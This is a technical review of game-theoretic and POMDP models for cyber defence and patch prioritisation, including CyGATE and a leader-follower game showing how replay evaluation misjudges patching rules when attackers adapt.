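*Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2019) reports that more than five months can pass between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its patch. In the meantime, a defender can remove something an exploit of the flaw needs, such as the connection between two machines.

These models describe an exploit by the capabilities an attacker needs beforehand and the capabilities they gain. In an example from *A Dynamic Control Scheme for the Secure Operation of Cyber-physical Systems* (Miehling, 2017), an attacker with capabilities 1 and 2 can use an exploit to gain capability 5. The state is the set of capabilities the attacker has, so the 16 capabilities in that example allow up to 65,536 states.

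In *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2015) treat the attack as a process that spreads by chance through an attack graph. Suppose an attacker needs both a stolen password and an open port to get into a database, and exploiting them succeeds with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. An attacker who has both gets in with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in each period. The defender can shut down services such as remote login, which removes any attacker capabilities that depend on them but inconveniences ordinary users.

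In this first version, Miehling and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms, so a single alert proves that the attacker has made progress, but silence is only weak evidence that they haven't. If the defender thinks the attacker has the password with probability 0.5, and a sensor would detect this with probability 0.6, a period without alerts lowers the defender's probability to 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. The more general model in the 2019 chapter also allows false alarms.

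Since the attacker's moves have fixed probabilities, the defender faces a POMDP, but it is too large to solve in advance for every belief. *A POMDP Approach to the Dynamic Defense of Large-Scale Cyber Networks* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2018) therefore has the defender plan during the attack, by simulating many possible continuations from the current belief and comparing the average cost of each action. This can lead the defender to protect bottlenecks in the attack graph, which stay bottlenecks even if the probabilities are somewhat wrong.

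Such planning needs a stream of alerts. Kouam and Rass consider a defender who receives no alerts, and so never updates the belief and treats the attacker as equally likely to be at any node except the targets. *Optimal Joint Defense and Monitoring for Networks Security under Uncertainty* describes how a defender with limited resources can plan where to monitor together with how to defend.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

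Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's probabilities are hard to estimate because attacks are targeted and rarely repeat. In *Adaptive Cyber Defense Against Multi-Stage Attacks Using Learning-Based POMDP*, Hu, Zhu and Liu (2020) let the defender learn these probabilities during the attack. As in conjectural online learning, the defender keeps a probability distribution over the unknown chances of success and acts on one set of values drawn from it at random, a method called Thompson sampling.

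To update the distribution, the defender counts how often the network moves from one state to another. Because the states are hidden, the defender treats the most likely state as certain when counting. A belief of 0.51 then has the same effect on the count as a belief of 0.99, and early mistakes about where the attacker is can lead the defender to wrong conclusions about how attacks work.

The defender also sees a score for how well each action turned out and uses it as evidence about the state. In Horák's games, the defender cannot see this score, because a visible loss would reveal the attacker. The better assumption depends on the attack, since victims notice ransomware but not a quiet theft of data.

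Hu and colleagues' faster algorithm updates a single value at each step, which cuts the updating time by a factor of about 1,000. In simulations, their algorithms beat a defender who chose actions at random, and the lead grew over time. This shows that a defender using the algorithms learns something, but random choice is a weak baseline, and a simple rule such as "reimage whichever machine last set off an alert" might do as well.

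A defender can also plan without probabilities, preparing for the worst case that fits the alerts, as in *A Supervisory Control Approach to Dynamic Cyber-Security* (2014). The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of computers. Miehling and colleagues point out that extreme caution is also risky, because an attacker may set off alerts just to make the defender shut down services.

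### What a strategic attacker adds

Suppose an intruder on a web server can attack a database directly or go through a backup machine. Each week the defender can block only one route, because blocking both would stop the company's own work. In the past, 80% of intruders took the direct route. A defender who treats this figure as fixed blocks the direct route every week and expects to stop 80% of intruders. Once intruders learn of this habit, they all go through the backup machine and the defender stops none.

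As in the earlier game with two servers, the remedy is to randomise. Blocking each route half the time stops half the intruders, whichever route they prefer.

In Miehling and colleagues' POMDP, the attacker's probabilities may depend on the defender's current action, so the model can include an intruder who goes around a visible block. But the probabilities stay the same when the defender adopts a new policy, so the model leaves out an intruder who studies the policy and waits for the week when the direct route is open. Miehling and colleagues list a game between two active players as a possible extension of their approach.

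The defender can move a block every week, but a patch normally stays in place. An attacker who discovers that the direct route no longer works can rule it out permanently, so randomising over patches hides less than randomising over blocks.

### Turning a hidden attack into a visible one

Khakpour and Parker, in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems*, model a game in which the defender can patch a flaw, stop a service or limit access to it. The strategic attacker sees everything, but the defender sees only some of the attacker's actions. In one example, patching a flaw that has given the attacker full control of a machine works with probability 0.85, and also takes that control away.

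A program called MulVAL builds the attack graph from rules. Under one rule in the extended version of *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022), an attacker can write to a file server if they can run code on a machine with access to it, the server shares a folder in a certain way, and the server has a particular flaw. The probabilities come from CVSS scores and expert judgement.

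Khakpour and Parker solve the game by removing the hidden steps. Suppose an attacker gains access to a login service with probability 0.8, in a hidden step, and then uses a flaw in the service to take the machine down with probability 0.74, in a visible step. The new game replaces the two steps with one visible step that succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.74 ≈ 0.59. With no hidden steps left, both players can see everything in the new game, so an existing tool, PRISM-games, can solve it.

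Khakpour and Parker prove that a winning strategy in the new game also wins in the original, but only if the defender can observe every attacker capability that triggers a defence. The objective also cannot count steps, so "keep the attacker out of the database" is allowed but "keep the attacker out for the next ten steps" is not.

Under the first condition, the defender responds only to what is visible and so needs no belief. The theorem therefore does not cover the defender in the running example, who recovers the host once the probability of compromise passes about 0.2, although the compromise is never visible. It also does not cover a defender who patches the database because several ambiguous alerts together suggest that someone has reached the web server.

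In their main test, Khakpour and Parker vary how many types of attacker action let the defender respond. The attack graph has 18 steps, and the attacker tries to take down a database server.

| Types of action that let the defender respond | Greatest probability of blocking the attack | Lowest total cost for a tax system | States in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 732 | 17,600 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 277 | 47,000 |
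| 6 | 0.68 | 205 | 97,000 |

Going from two types to four more than doubles the chance of blocking the attack. Going from four to six hardly changes it, though the defender still saves money by responding earlier. This is a reason for security teams to choose carefully which events to monitor before they debate the order of patches, although the numbers come from one scenario.

Hiding actions also makes the game smaller. In one experiment, the number of states and transitions fell from about 9.7 million with full observation to 0.6 million with four hidden actions. Hidden information makes the game easier here, unlike in HSVI, because the defender no longer tries to reason about what it cannot see.

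### Patch games and CyGATE

Two earlier games address patch selection without modeling a hidden state. PatchRank (2019) orders updates for industrial control systems, and SmartPatch (2022) extends that work. Jiang and colleagues describe both as two-player games that rank patches by the risk remaining after patching. Both games keep the vulnerabilities and the attacker's payoffs fixed, and they take little account of how far an attack has progressed.

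CyGATE is Jiang and colleagues' attempt to put patching into a POSG in which both players lack information. The first version of the paper dates from August 2025, and they have since rewritten it. The state has five parts:

$$S = (k, \phi, s_{patch}, s_{comp}, s_{det})$$

| Part | Possible values | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$, the stage of the attack | Seven stages, from scouting to the final goal | Knows it | Estimates it |
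| $s_{patch}$, for each vulnerability | Patched or not | Estimates it | Knows it from system logs |
| $s_{comp}$, for each asset | Clean, partly or fully compromised | Estimates it | Estimates it |
| $s_{det}$, confidence that there is an attacker | Any number from 0 to 1 | Estimates it | Estimates it |
| $\phi$, risk features | Severity, business value, recent attempts and others | Sees part of it | Sees part of it |

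With eight assets and, say, 20 vulnerabilities, the stage, compromise status and patch status alone give 7 × 3⁸ × 2²⁰ states, or about 48 billion. The other two parts of the state make the number infinite, because $s_{det}$ can be any number between 0 and 1. HSVI's convergence theorem requires finitely many states, so it does not cover this game as written.

CyGATE keeps the beliefs manageable by storing a separate distribution for each vulnerability and each asset. These factored beliefs lose the links between machines that make lateral movement predictable. Neither player forms a belief about the other's belief.

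The defender updates the probability of each attack stage with Bayes' rule, using a fixed likelihood for each observation at each stage. In a POSG, the update also depends on the attacker's strategy. A defender who leaves that strategy out is in effect using a POMDP belief, which becomes wrong if attackers change their behaviour in response to the patches.

Jiang and colleagues also leave a gap in how the defender learns that an asset is compromised. The defender starts out certain that every asset is clean, and Bayes' rule alone can never raise the probability of compromise above zero. The defender in the running example avoids this by predicting new compromises before taking the alert into account. Jiang and colleagues describe such a prediction for the stage of the attack but not for the assets.

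### One failed exploit

The attacker in CyGATE does not know which flaws the defender has patched and learns by trying them. After a failure, the new belief that a flaw is patched is

$$b' = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + q\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the old belief, 0.9 is the paper's probability of failure if the flaw is patched, and $q$ is the probability of failure if it is not. Suppose $b$ = 0.3 and $q$ = 0.4. Then $b'$ = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28) = 0.49. A second failure raises the belief to 0.68 and a third to 0.83. The attacker gives up on a flaw when the belief passes a set threshold, so with a threshold of 0.6 they would move on after the second failure.

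The value 0.9 implies that one attempt in ten succeeds even against a patched flaw. Elsewhere in the paper, patching reduces the chance of exploitation to zero, and a successful exploit convinces the attacker that the flaw is unpatched. At a 10% success rate against patched flaws, a success should lower the attacker's belief that the flaw is patched from 0.3 to 0.07, not to zero.

The difference matters if the defender patches the flaw after the attacker has used it. The attacker's belief then stays at zero, however many attempts fail. The belief was meant to make the attacker stop trying, but CyGATE has to rely on a separate limit on consecutive failures for that.

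### How the defender ranks patches

The ranking starts from a risk-to-cost ratio for each vulnerability $v$ on each asset $a$:

$$RCR(v,a) = \frac{BV(a)\cdot I(v)\cdot L(v)}{PC(v,a)}$$

$BV$ is the asset's business value, $I$ the share of that value an exploit would destroy, $L$ the likelihood of exploitation and $PC$ the cost of patching. A flaw on a $50,000 database server with $I$ = 0.6 and $L$ = 0.2 has an expected loss of $6,000. With a $300 patch, the ratio of expected loss to patching cost is 20. A flaw on a $10,000 workstation with $I$ = 0.9, $L$ = 0.5 and a $100 patch has a ratio of 45, so it comes first.

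The cost of a patch includes downtime, which CyGATE makes proportional to the asset's value. For a very valuable asset, downtime may account for most of the cost. Business value then largely cancels out of the ratio, because it is in both the numerator and the denominator.

CyGATE brings it back by ranking the assets separately. In each step the defender

1. updates the beliefs and sets a budget for the step;
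2. scores each asset by its business value, its position in the network, how critical it is and how recently someone attacked it;
3. multiplies the score by 1.5 if the asset appears compromised, and by a factor that depends on the probable stage of the attack;
4. combines the asset's score with the risk-to-cost ratio and other signals for each of its unpatched flaws;
5. patches from the top of the list until it reaches the budget or the limit on patches per step.

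The two tiers address a weakness of ranking flaws one by one, which can overlook that a cheap web server may be the only way into an expensive database. The factor of 1.5 is harder to justify. Patching a machine the attacker already controls may stop them from gaining higher privileges, but it does not remove them. In CyGATE, that takes a separate reset. If the attacker has taken the web server, the money may be better spent on the machines they have yet to reach.

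The defender's beliefs affect the ranking through the other factor in step 3 and through two policy terms, one multiplying asset scores and the other multiplying flaw scores. If a later attack stage doubled every score, the order of the patches would stay the same. The contribution of the hidden-information part of the model therefore depends on how much these terms vary across assets and flaws. Jiang and colleagues do not test the policy without these terms.

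### The threat scores

The likelihood $L$ comes from a pipeline built around Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The pipeline retrieves documents about a flaw from a collection covering 190,310 CVEs. A regression model then combines the retrieved evidence with CVSS, EPSS and KEV into a score between 0 and 1. A second model scores the threat to each asset.

It is unclear how much the language model adds. The regression models learn from data that Jiang and colleagues constructed partly from EPSS and KEV, and they also take EPSS and KEV as inputs, so the resulting score may end up close to EPSS. The paper does not include a run with plain EPSS in place of $L$, which would have settled the question.

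The simulation also uses $L$ to rank flaws for the defender, choose targets for the attacker, and adjust the probability that an exploit succeeds, so the defender's forecast is partly right by construction. A real defender would sometimes rate a flaw as harmless just before attackers began using it, and the simulation doesn't test how well CyGATE would perform in that case.

### Learning which signals to trust

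CyGATE uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, to decide how much weight to give each signal. The learner keeps a table of values $Q(x,w)$ for using weight setting $w$ in situation $x$. After each step, it updates the entry it used:

$$Q(x,w) \leftarrow Q(x,w) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{w'} Q(x',w') - Q(x,w)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $x'$ is the next situation and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The learner picks from a few preset weightings. One gives 40% of the weight to the risk-to-cost ratio and 20% to CVSS, and another gives 30% to whether an exploit is available and 20% to its use in ransomware.

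A situation consists of three rounded numbers: the share of assets compromised, the number of unpatched flaws with a CVSS score of at least 7.0, and the share of the budget left. The defender is not supposed to know the first number, but Jiang and colleagues do not explain whether the learner gets the true share or an estimate. If it gets the true share, it has information that the defender should not have and that the fixed rules in the comparison do not use.

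In Jiang and colleagues' example reward, 30% depends on the value of uncompromised assets, 25% on that value relative to patching costs, 25% on the number of patches applied and 20% on a penalty for critical flaws left open. The third component rewards applying a patch even if it blocks nothing, which may help explain why CyGATE spent nearly all its money in the test.

### The test

The simulated company has an office network, a public web server and an industrial control segment. The attacker imitates APT3, a hacking group whose methods are well documented. The attacker starts with $15,000 and the defender with $7,500. Jiang and colleagues ran each of five patching rules 100 times. The last column subtracts the patching cost from the protected value.

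| Rule | Runs with no compromise | Protected value | Patching cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS only | 7% | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 |
| CVSS and exploit information | 6% | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 |
| Business value | 11% | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 |
| Cost-benefit | 7% | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 |
| CyGATE | 21% | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 |

CyGATE protects the most value and most often prevents any compromise, though the attacker still compromises something in 79% of runs. Its patches also cost the most. They cost $3,381 more than those chosen by the business-value rule and protect $3,120 more in value.

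The business-value rule has a net value $261 higher than the $168,244 that Jiang and colleagues present as a strength of CyGATE. The gap is too small to mean much by itself, but it matters for their own efficiency test, which a rule fails if another has at least as high a net value at no greater cost. CyGATE fails because the business-value rule has a higher net value and costs no more.

The business-value rule also left almost half its budget unspent, and the paper does not explain why. CyGATE's advantage in protected value might come from choosing better patches or from spending more. A comparison at equal spending would separate the two. An organisation might still prefer CyGATE if any breach brings costs that the model omits, such as legal action, because avoiding a breach altogether then matters more.

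### Is 21% better than 11%?

CyGATE prevented any compromise in 21 of 100 runs, compared with 11 of 100 for the business-value rule. CyGATE is probably better by this measure, but the difference could be luck. If the two rules were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about 8% of the time by Fisher's exact test. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly zero to 20 percentage points.

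The evidence against the other three rules is stronger. With 21 successes against 6 or 7, the corresponding probability is below 1%, and it stays below 5% after correcting for four comparisons. About 200 runs of each rule would have given an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 21% and 11%. Simulated runs usually take little computing time, so this doubt was avoidable.

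Jiang and colleagues trained CyGATE's defender in the same APT3 simulation they used to test it, while the other rules had no training. More runs would not correct for this. The result shows that CyGATE can adapt to this attacker on this network. A different hacking group, or the same group on a different network, would better test whether the learned weights are useful elsewhere.

### What happened at each stage

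Jiang and colleagues also report how often the attacker succeeded at each stage. CyGATE had the lowest attacker success rates for initial access (47.2%), lateral movement (17.8%), and data theft (14.9%). The low rate for lateral movement is consistent with the aim of protecting machines that lead to others.

The CyGATE paper claims that CyGATE also had the lowest rate of persistence, meaning that the attacker secures lasting access, but the paper's table contradicts this. The attacker achieved persistence 37.5% of the time against CyGATE and 28.3% against the rule that uses CVSS and exploit information. Attempts to gain higher privileges also succeeded much less often against that rule, at 30.9% compared with 47.2% against CyGATE.

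The simpler rule therefore seems to have been better at limiting what an attacker could do on a machine they had reached, while CyGATE was better at stopping them from reaching the next one. Which is preferable might depend on the company, since one with a few critical machines might want something different from one with many interchangeable ones.

### Whether CyGATE solves the game

In CyGATE, the attacker follows rules for choosing tactics and targets, and the defender learns weights that work well against those rules. CyGATE does not compute an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how exploitable the resulting strategies are, so a smarter attacker might do far more damage.

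The zero-sum label doesn't fit either, because each side pays costs that the other does not receive. With no equilibrium strategy to limit the defender's expected loss, CyGATE's results hold only for the attacker in the simulation. (The formula for the defender's long-term objective also minimises a payoff that the text says the defender maximises, which must be a slip.)

In Jiang and colleagues' analysis of CyGATE, choosing the attacker's target takes time proportional to 3ⁿ for n assets in the worst case, although they describe CyGATE as a "polynomial-time POSG solution". There are 6,561 combinations for eight assets and about 7 × 10²³ for 50.

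The exponential term may be avoidable, because the attacker's beliefs treat assets as independent and the formula for a target's expected value sums over only two levels of compromise. Each step would then take polynomial time. But this would be the time needed to run the players' rules, and finding strategies that neither player could improve is much harder.

One way to measure how much is missing would be to freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker did much better than the simulated APT3, the 21% figure would apply to an attacker that had not yet learned how the defender chooses patches.

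## How attackers respond to a patching rule

The simulated attacker in CyGATE never adapts to how the defender chooses patches, and tests based on records of real attacks have the same weakness. In these tests, which Jiang and colleagues call fixed-response replay, an analyst takes a list of past exploits, works out which flaws each patching rule would have fixed in time, and prefers the rule that would have left the least exposure. Even a careful replay, which limits each rule to the information available on the day of the decision, assumes that attackers would have written the same exploits whichever rule defenders followed.

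It is reasonable to assume that attackers won't adapt when one company changes its patching rule, because few would notice. But if most organisations start fixing a certain kind of flaw within days, exploits for those flaws earn less and attackers have a reason to develop exploits for other kinds.

Jiang and colleagues' rewritten paper on patch selection replaces CyGATE's POSG with a leader-follower game in which the attacker knows the network and the defenders' patching rule, and neither side updates a belief. The defenders learn which flaws attackers have exploited only when a public catalog lists them. Removing the hidden state makes the game small enough to calculate the attacker's response exactly.

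### Earlier patching models

Some planning models also assume that the attacker does not adapt to patching. Goohs, Mier and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial Bag of Tricks*, treat patching as a knapsack problem, in which the defender picks the patches that remove the most hazard within a budget. Their attacker chooses flaws in proportion to a public hazard score such as CVSS, and keeps trying high-scoring flaws even after the defender has patched them. They call this assumption overly simplistic and suggest that defenders learn attackers' preferences from experience. They also note that public scores can help attackers work out what defenders are patching.

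Jiang and colleagues summarise a 2015 search game by Gianini and colleagues in which the attacker can respond. The defender picks one of two flaws to patch while the attacker picks one to attack. If no fixed pair of choices is stable, both players choose at random, as in the earlier game with two servers. A second example has two rounds, alternating moves and partial observation, so it is closer to a POSG than Jiang and colleagues' new game is.

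The players in the search game choose individual patches and attacks. Jiang and colleagues instead compare rules for spending a budget, of the kind a government could publish, and make the attacker pay for each exploit.

### A rule that attackers can read

The US government was publishing patching rules before the KEV catalog existed. Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 19-02 covered internet-accessible federal systems. In 2021, BOD 22-01 ordered federal agencies to fix the flaws in the new catalog by set deadlines, though it did not penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

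BOD 26-04 replaced both directives in June 2026 and bases how urgently a flaw must be repaired on exposure, KEV status, automation and technical impact. 陳 (2026), in the iThome article *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, reports that agencies must act within 3, 14 or 60 days, or at the next upgrade. The three-day limit applies to a flaw on a public system that attackers have already exploited, if they can automate the exploit or use it to take full control. Most KEV deadlines used to be 14 to 21 days.

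In some cases, CISA also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before the patch.

The rule is spreading beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. CISA's acting director has "strongly" encouraged all of its partners to take similar steps, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Attackers can also read the criteria and estimate how long each kind of flaw will stay unpatched.

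### What an exploit costs

Whether an attacker responds to a patching rule depends partly on the price of a new exploit, which AI is lowering. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated run that found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches, at an API cost of $1.2 million. The flaws let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it. Developing a working exploit cost $359 on average, and the full workflow cost $1,279 per exploit. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI presents both figures as upper bounds.

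Kovacs (2026) points out in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI used an unreleased model, so these prices are not yet available to every attacker. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* covers models that anyone can use. In its tests, finding one critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, cost $43 in July 2026 and $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, and its figures cover finding a flaw, not turning it into an attack.

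Neither set of figures includes an attacker's other expenses, such as the cost of getting onto the machine. Even so, cheaper exploits could make it worthwhile for attackers to target flaws they now ignore.

### The leader-follower game

The main version of Jiang and colleagues' game has eight flaws and lasts eight periods. Each flaw becomes public in one of the first four periods and is present in 20 to 100 places, which can be thought of as hosts. An exploited flaw causes damage every period on each host that still has it. This damage is 1 per host on hosts reachable from the internet and 0.25 on others, and it doubles if attackers can automate the exploit. Defenders see only a score that estimates this damage.

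In each period, the defenders

1. suffer the damage from flaws that attackers are exploiting;
2. repair 5% of the remaining hosts for every published flaw, as routine maintenance;
3. spend a patching budget that covers another 5% of the original total number of vulnerable hosts, following their rule.

With the usual delay, the catalog lists a flaw two periods after exploitation begins, and only if the flaw has a remedy.

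| Rule | How defenders spend the budget |
|---|---|
| Evidence-first | On flaws in the catalog, then on others in order of score |
| Score-first | In order of score, ignoring the catalog |
| Status quo | 80% on flaws in the catalog, and the rest in order of score |

The attacker sees the rule and then decides which exploits to develop. Each plan either includes or omits an exploit for each of the eight flaws, so there are 2⁸ = 256 plans. The attacker's payoff is the total damage minus the cost of the exploits.

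The attacker usually picks a good plan but not always the best one. The probability of plan $S$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{4\,u(S)}{v}\right)$$

where $u(S)$ is the attacker's payoff and $v$ is the damage an average flaw would cause if attackers exploited it from the start and nobody patched it. A plan that pays $v/4$ more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

An attacker who responds to rule $r$ chooses plan $S$ with probability $P_r(S)$. Defenders who follow rule $\pi$ then lose $\ell_\pi(S)$, so their expected loss is

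$$J(\pi \mid r) = \sum_S P_r(S)\,\ell_\pi(S)$$

Replay calculates $J(\pi \mid \pi_0)$, which tests every rule $\pi$ against the attacks made in response to the status quo rule, $\pi_0$. Policy-specific evaluation calculates $J(\pi \mid \pi)$, which tests each rule against the attacks made in response to that rule.

### A reversal with two flaws

Jiang and colleagues use an example small enough to check by hand to show how the two evaluations can give different results. Flaw A is on 40 hosts and causes damage of 2 per host per period. Flaw B is on 100 hosts and causes damage of 1 per host per period. Only B has a remedy, so the catalog never lists A. The defenders can repair 7 hosts per period in addition to routine maintenance, and the attacker always chooses the best plan. The table shows the defenders' total loss.

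| Exploits developed | Status quo | Evidence-first | Score-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 228.8 | 228.8 | 228.8 |
| B only | 594.6 | 574.9 | 650.5 |
| A and B | 935.1 | 954.8 | 879.2 |

Suppose each exploit costs the attacker 360. Under the status quo, the attacker develops B, which causes damage of 594.6. Adding A would cause only about 341 more, which is less than it would cost, so the record contains attacks on B alone. Replaying those attacks gives a loss of 574.9 for evidence-first and 650.5 for score-first, so evidence-first appears better by 75.6.

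If defenders adopt evidence-first, they move their whole budget to B as soon as the catalog lists it, and A stays exposed for longer. An exploit for A then adds 379.9 to the damage, more than it costs to develop, so the attacker develops exploits for both A and B, and the defenders lose 954.8. Under score-first, defenders repair A early and an exploit for it would add only 228.8, so the attacker does not develop one. The defenders then lose 650.5, which is 304.3 less than under evidence-first.

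The rankings are opposite only when an exploit costs between about 341 and 380. At a cost of 620, replay fails in another way. No exploit is worth its cost under the status quo, so the record is empty and both rules appear to have no losses. But score-first leaves B exposed long enough that an exploit for it is worth 650.5 to the attacker, who then develops one.

Oddly, defenders in the example can repair A although it has no remedy. A fifth of the flaws in the main experiments also have no remedy. If defenders could not fix such flaws at all, score-first would lose part of its advantage.

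### Results with eight flaws

Jiang and colleagues chose their main tests before running them on 1,600 randomly generated sets of flaws. The defenders' score ranked two flaws of unequal severity correctly 70% of the time. The table shows the cost of an average exploit as a share of $v$, and how much the defenders' loss differed between the two rules.

| Cost of an exploit | Replay | With the attacker's response |
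|---|---|---|
| 21% of $v$ | Score-first better by 36.7 | Score-first better by 82.8 |
| 71% of $v$ | Evidence-first better by 23.3 | Score-first better by 36.0 |
| 119% of $v$ | Evidence-first better by 47.2 | Evidence-first better by 82.1 |

At the middle cost, evidence-first does better in replay by 3.0% of the status-quo loss, but score-first does better by 4.7% when the attacker responds. The main reason is that the attacker develops more exploits against evidence-first, an average of 3.68 compared with 3.19 against score-first. Against score-first, the attacker drops some of the less damaging exploits and keeps the more damaging ones, which offsets about half of this effect.

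Severity is a better guide than the catalog when exploits are cheap, because attackers develop most of them and being in the catalog does little to set a flaw apart. When exploits are expensive, the few flaws in the catalog are the ones that matter, which favours evidence-first. A less accurate severity score also favours it.

A different attack record would not have corrected the mistake, because any single record leaves out how the attacker's behaviour changes from one rule to the other. At the middle cost, evidence-first still did better in replay, whether both rules faced the attacks that evidence-first provokes or those that score-first provokes.

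However, the two evaluations disagreed at only 3 of the 21 costs tested, and clearly at only 2. The disagreement at the middle cost disappeared when the attacker could finish only one exploit per period. In a smaller set of runs with 32 flaws, the disagreement was larger, with gaps of 6.0% and 8.6% in opposite directions at a cost of 84% of $v$.

Evidence-first resembles BOD 22-01, which relied on the catalog. The closest match to BOD 26-04 is a rule that repairs listed flaws first and then unlisted ones, each in order of score, because the game's measure of damage uses exposure and automation. This combined rule usually beat plain evidence-first. With exploits at 42% of $v$, it beat score-first by 11.9 points in replay but lost to it by 41.3 points when the attacker responded. These results do not test BOD 26-04 itself, which sets deadlines rather than dividing a fixed budget.

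### What attackers believe about adoption

An attacker who has read a new rule still has to guess how many organisations follow it. Jiang and colleagues represent this guess by a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The attacker values a plan at

$$u(S) = \ell_{\pi_0}(S) + a\,\big[\ell_\pi(S) - \ell_{\pi_0}(S)\big] - C(S)$$

where $C(S)$ is the cost of the exploits. In the main analysis, every defender has in fact adopted the new rule. If the attacker thinks nobody has ($a = 0$), the result is the same as in replay, and if the attacker thinks everybody has ($a = 1$), it is the same as in policy-specific evaluation.

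In the example with two flaws, an exploit for A under evidence-first is worth about 341 at $a = 0$ and 380 at $a = 1$. Developing it costs 360, so the attacker starts once $a$ passes about 0.49. With eight flaws and exploits at 71% of $v$, the better rule changes from evidence-first to score-first at a believed share of 43% (95% interval 32% to 54%).

The believed share is an input to the game, whereas an attacker in a POSG would estimate it by scanning networks and revise it when an exploit failed. The result measures how much the belief matters, but not how quickly real attackers would form it.

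Replay is safer for an organisation that is too small to influence attackers. As the share of adopters approaches zero, replay correctly estimates the adopters' own losses. Its estimate of the effect on organisations that kept the old rule can still be wrong, because even a small change in which exploits attackers develop affects all of them.

### How far replay can overstate a loss

Replay can make a rule look worse than it is, if the rule would have discouraged some of the attacks in the record. For an attacker who always chooses the best plan, Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Let $S_0$ be the attacker's best plan against the status quo and $S_1$ the best plan against the new rule. Since $S_1$ is at least as good as $S_0$ against the new rule,

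$$\ell_\pi(S_1) - C(S_1) \ge \ell_\pi(S_0) - C(S_0)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ell_\pi(S_0) - \ell_\pi(S_1) \le C(S_0) - C(S_1)$$

The left side is the drop from the loss in replay to the loss after the attacker responds, and the right side is what the attacker saves on exploits. In the two-flaw example where exploits cost 580, the attacker develops B under the status quo, and evidence-first has a loss of 574.9 in replay. Under evidence-first, B is no longer worth developing, so the true loss is zero. The drop of 574.9 is just below the 580 that the attacker saves.

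If exploits cost nothing, the attacker has no spending to cut, so replay can understate a loss but never overstate it. As exploit prices fall, replay therefore becomes more likely to underestimate a rule's losses than to overestimate them, though both rules in a comparison may benefit equally.

The simple limit does not apply to the main experiments because the attacker in them sometimes chooses a worse plan. The general version of the limit adds a term for how unpredictable the attacker's choices are.

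### Ranking flaws by a forecast

Defenders can also rank flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them, which is what EPSS estimates. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on exploitation under the status quo, using features such as a flaw's score and the number of vulnerable hosts. They then froze the predictor and compared ranking by its forecasts alone with score-first ranking.

When exploits cost 84% of $v$, replay estimated that the forecast would bring a gain of 2.6% of the status-quo loss. After adoption, the forecast did 11.9% worse than score-first because attackers had moved to flaws that the predictor rated as unlikely targets, which defenders therefore patched late. The predictor correctly ordered 65.3% of pairs of flaws by their chance of exploitation when defenders used score-first, but 56.8% when they used its own forecasts. Guessing would give 50%. Replay's results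 differed from those after attackers responded at 12 of the 21 exploit costs, so this failure was much more widespread than the one involving evidence-first.

Retraining on the latest attacks did not solve the problem. Over ten rounds, the forecast alternated between losing about 70 to 84 points against score-first and roughly matching it. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training each new predictor on where attackers had gone under the previous one. When defenders followed the new predictor, attackers moved back. Averaging the training data over several rounds reduced the swings, but the forecast still lost about 2% at this exploit cost. It gained about 14% when exploits were so expensive that attackers developed few of them.

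Multiplying the forecast by the severity score worked better. This rule gained 1.1% over score-first after adoption, and with retraining it was never noticeably worse at the three costs tested. An attacker who avoids the flaws it ranks highly is left with less damaging ones. Ranking by the forecast alone may leave a very damaging flaw unpatched because nobody has attacked it yet.

A patching rule can become less accurate and still reduce losses. A rule that used the exact exploitation probabilities from the status quo also became much less accurate once defenders adopted it, but it cut losses by 139 points compared with score-first. If a forecast leads defenders to block the most likely attacks, it will look wrong about those attacks afterward. None of these tests used EPSS, whose inputs and updates differ from those of the simple predictor.

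### Costs without a scale

The exploit costs and the accuracy of the severity score are synthetic, so OpenAI's prices don't show which row of the results applies today. An exploit that costs $1,279 would correspond to the middle row if an average unpatched flaw were worth about $1,800 to the attacker, and to the row with the lowest exploit cost if the flaw were worth $6,000. Jiang and colleagues have no data on that value, which would differ greatly between a ransomware gang and a spy agency.

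One version of the model takes two of its inputs from public records of 244,134 CVEs: the share of flaws that attackers can reach over a network and the share that they can exploit automatically. In this version, the clear reversals occurred where attackers developed exploits for 38% to 70% of flaws under the status quo. Real attackers exploit only a small percentage of published flaws. The model's percentages are not directly comparable with real exploitation rates, but the gap suggests that evidence-first and score-first are not currently near the point where replay picks the wrong one.

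Replay was still misleading when exploitation was rare. With attackers developing 2% of exploits, evidence-first beat score-first in both evaluations, but its advantage was 15 points under replay and 91 points when attackers responded to the rule. Ranking by forecast alone gained 26 points under replay but lost an estimated 11 points after adoption, with an interval that included zero.

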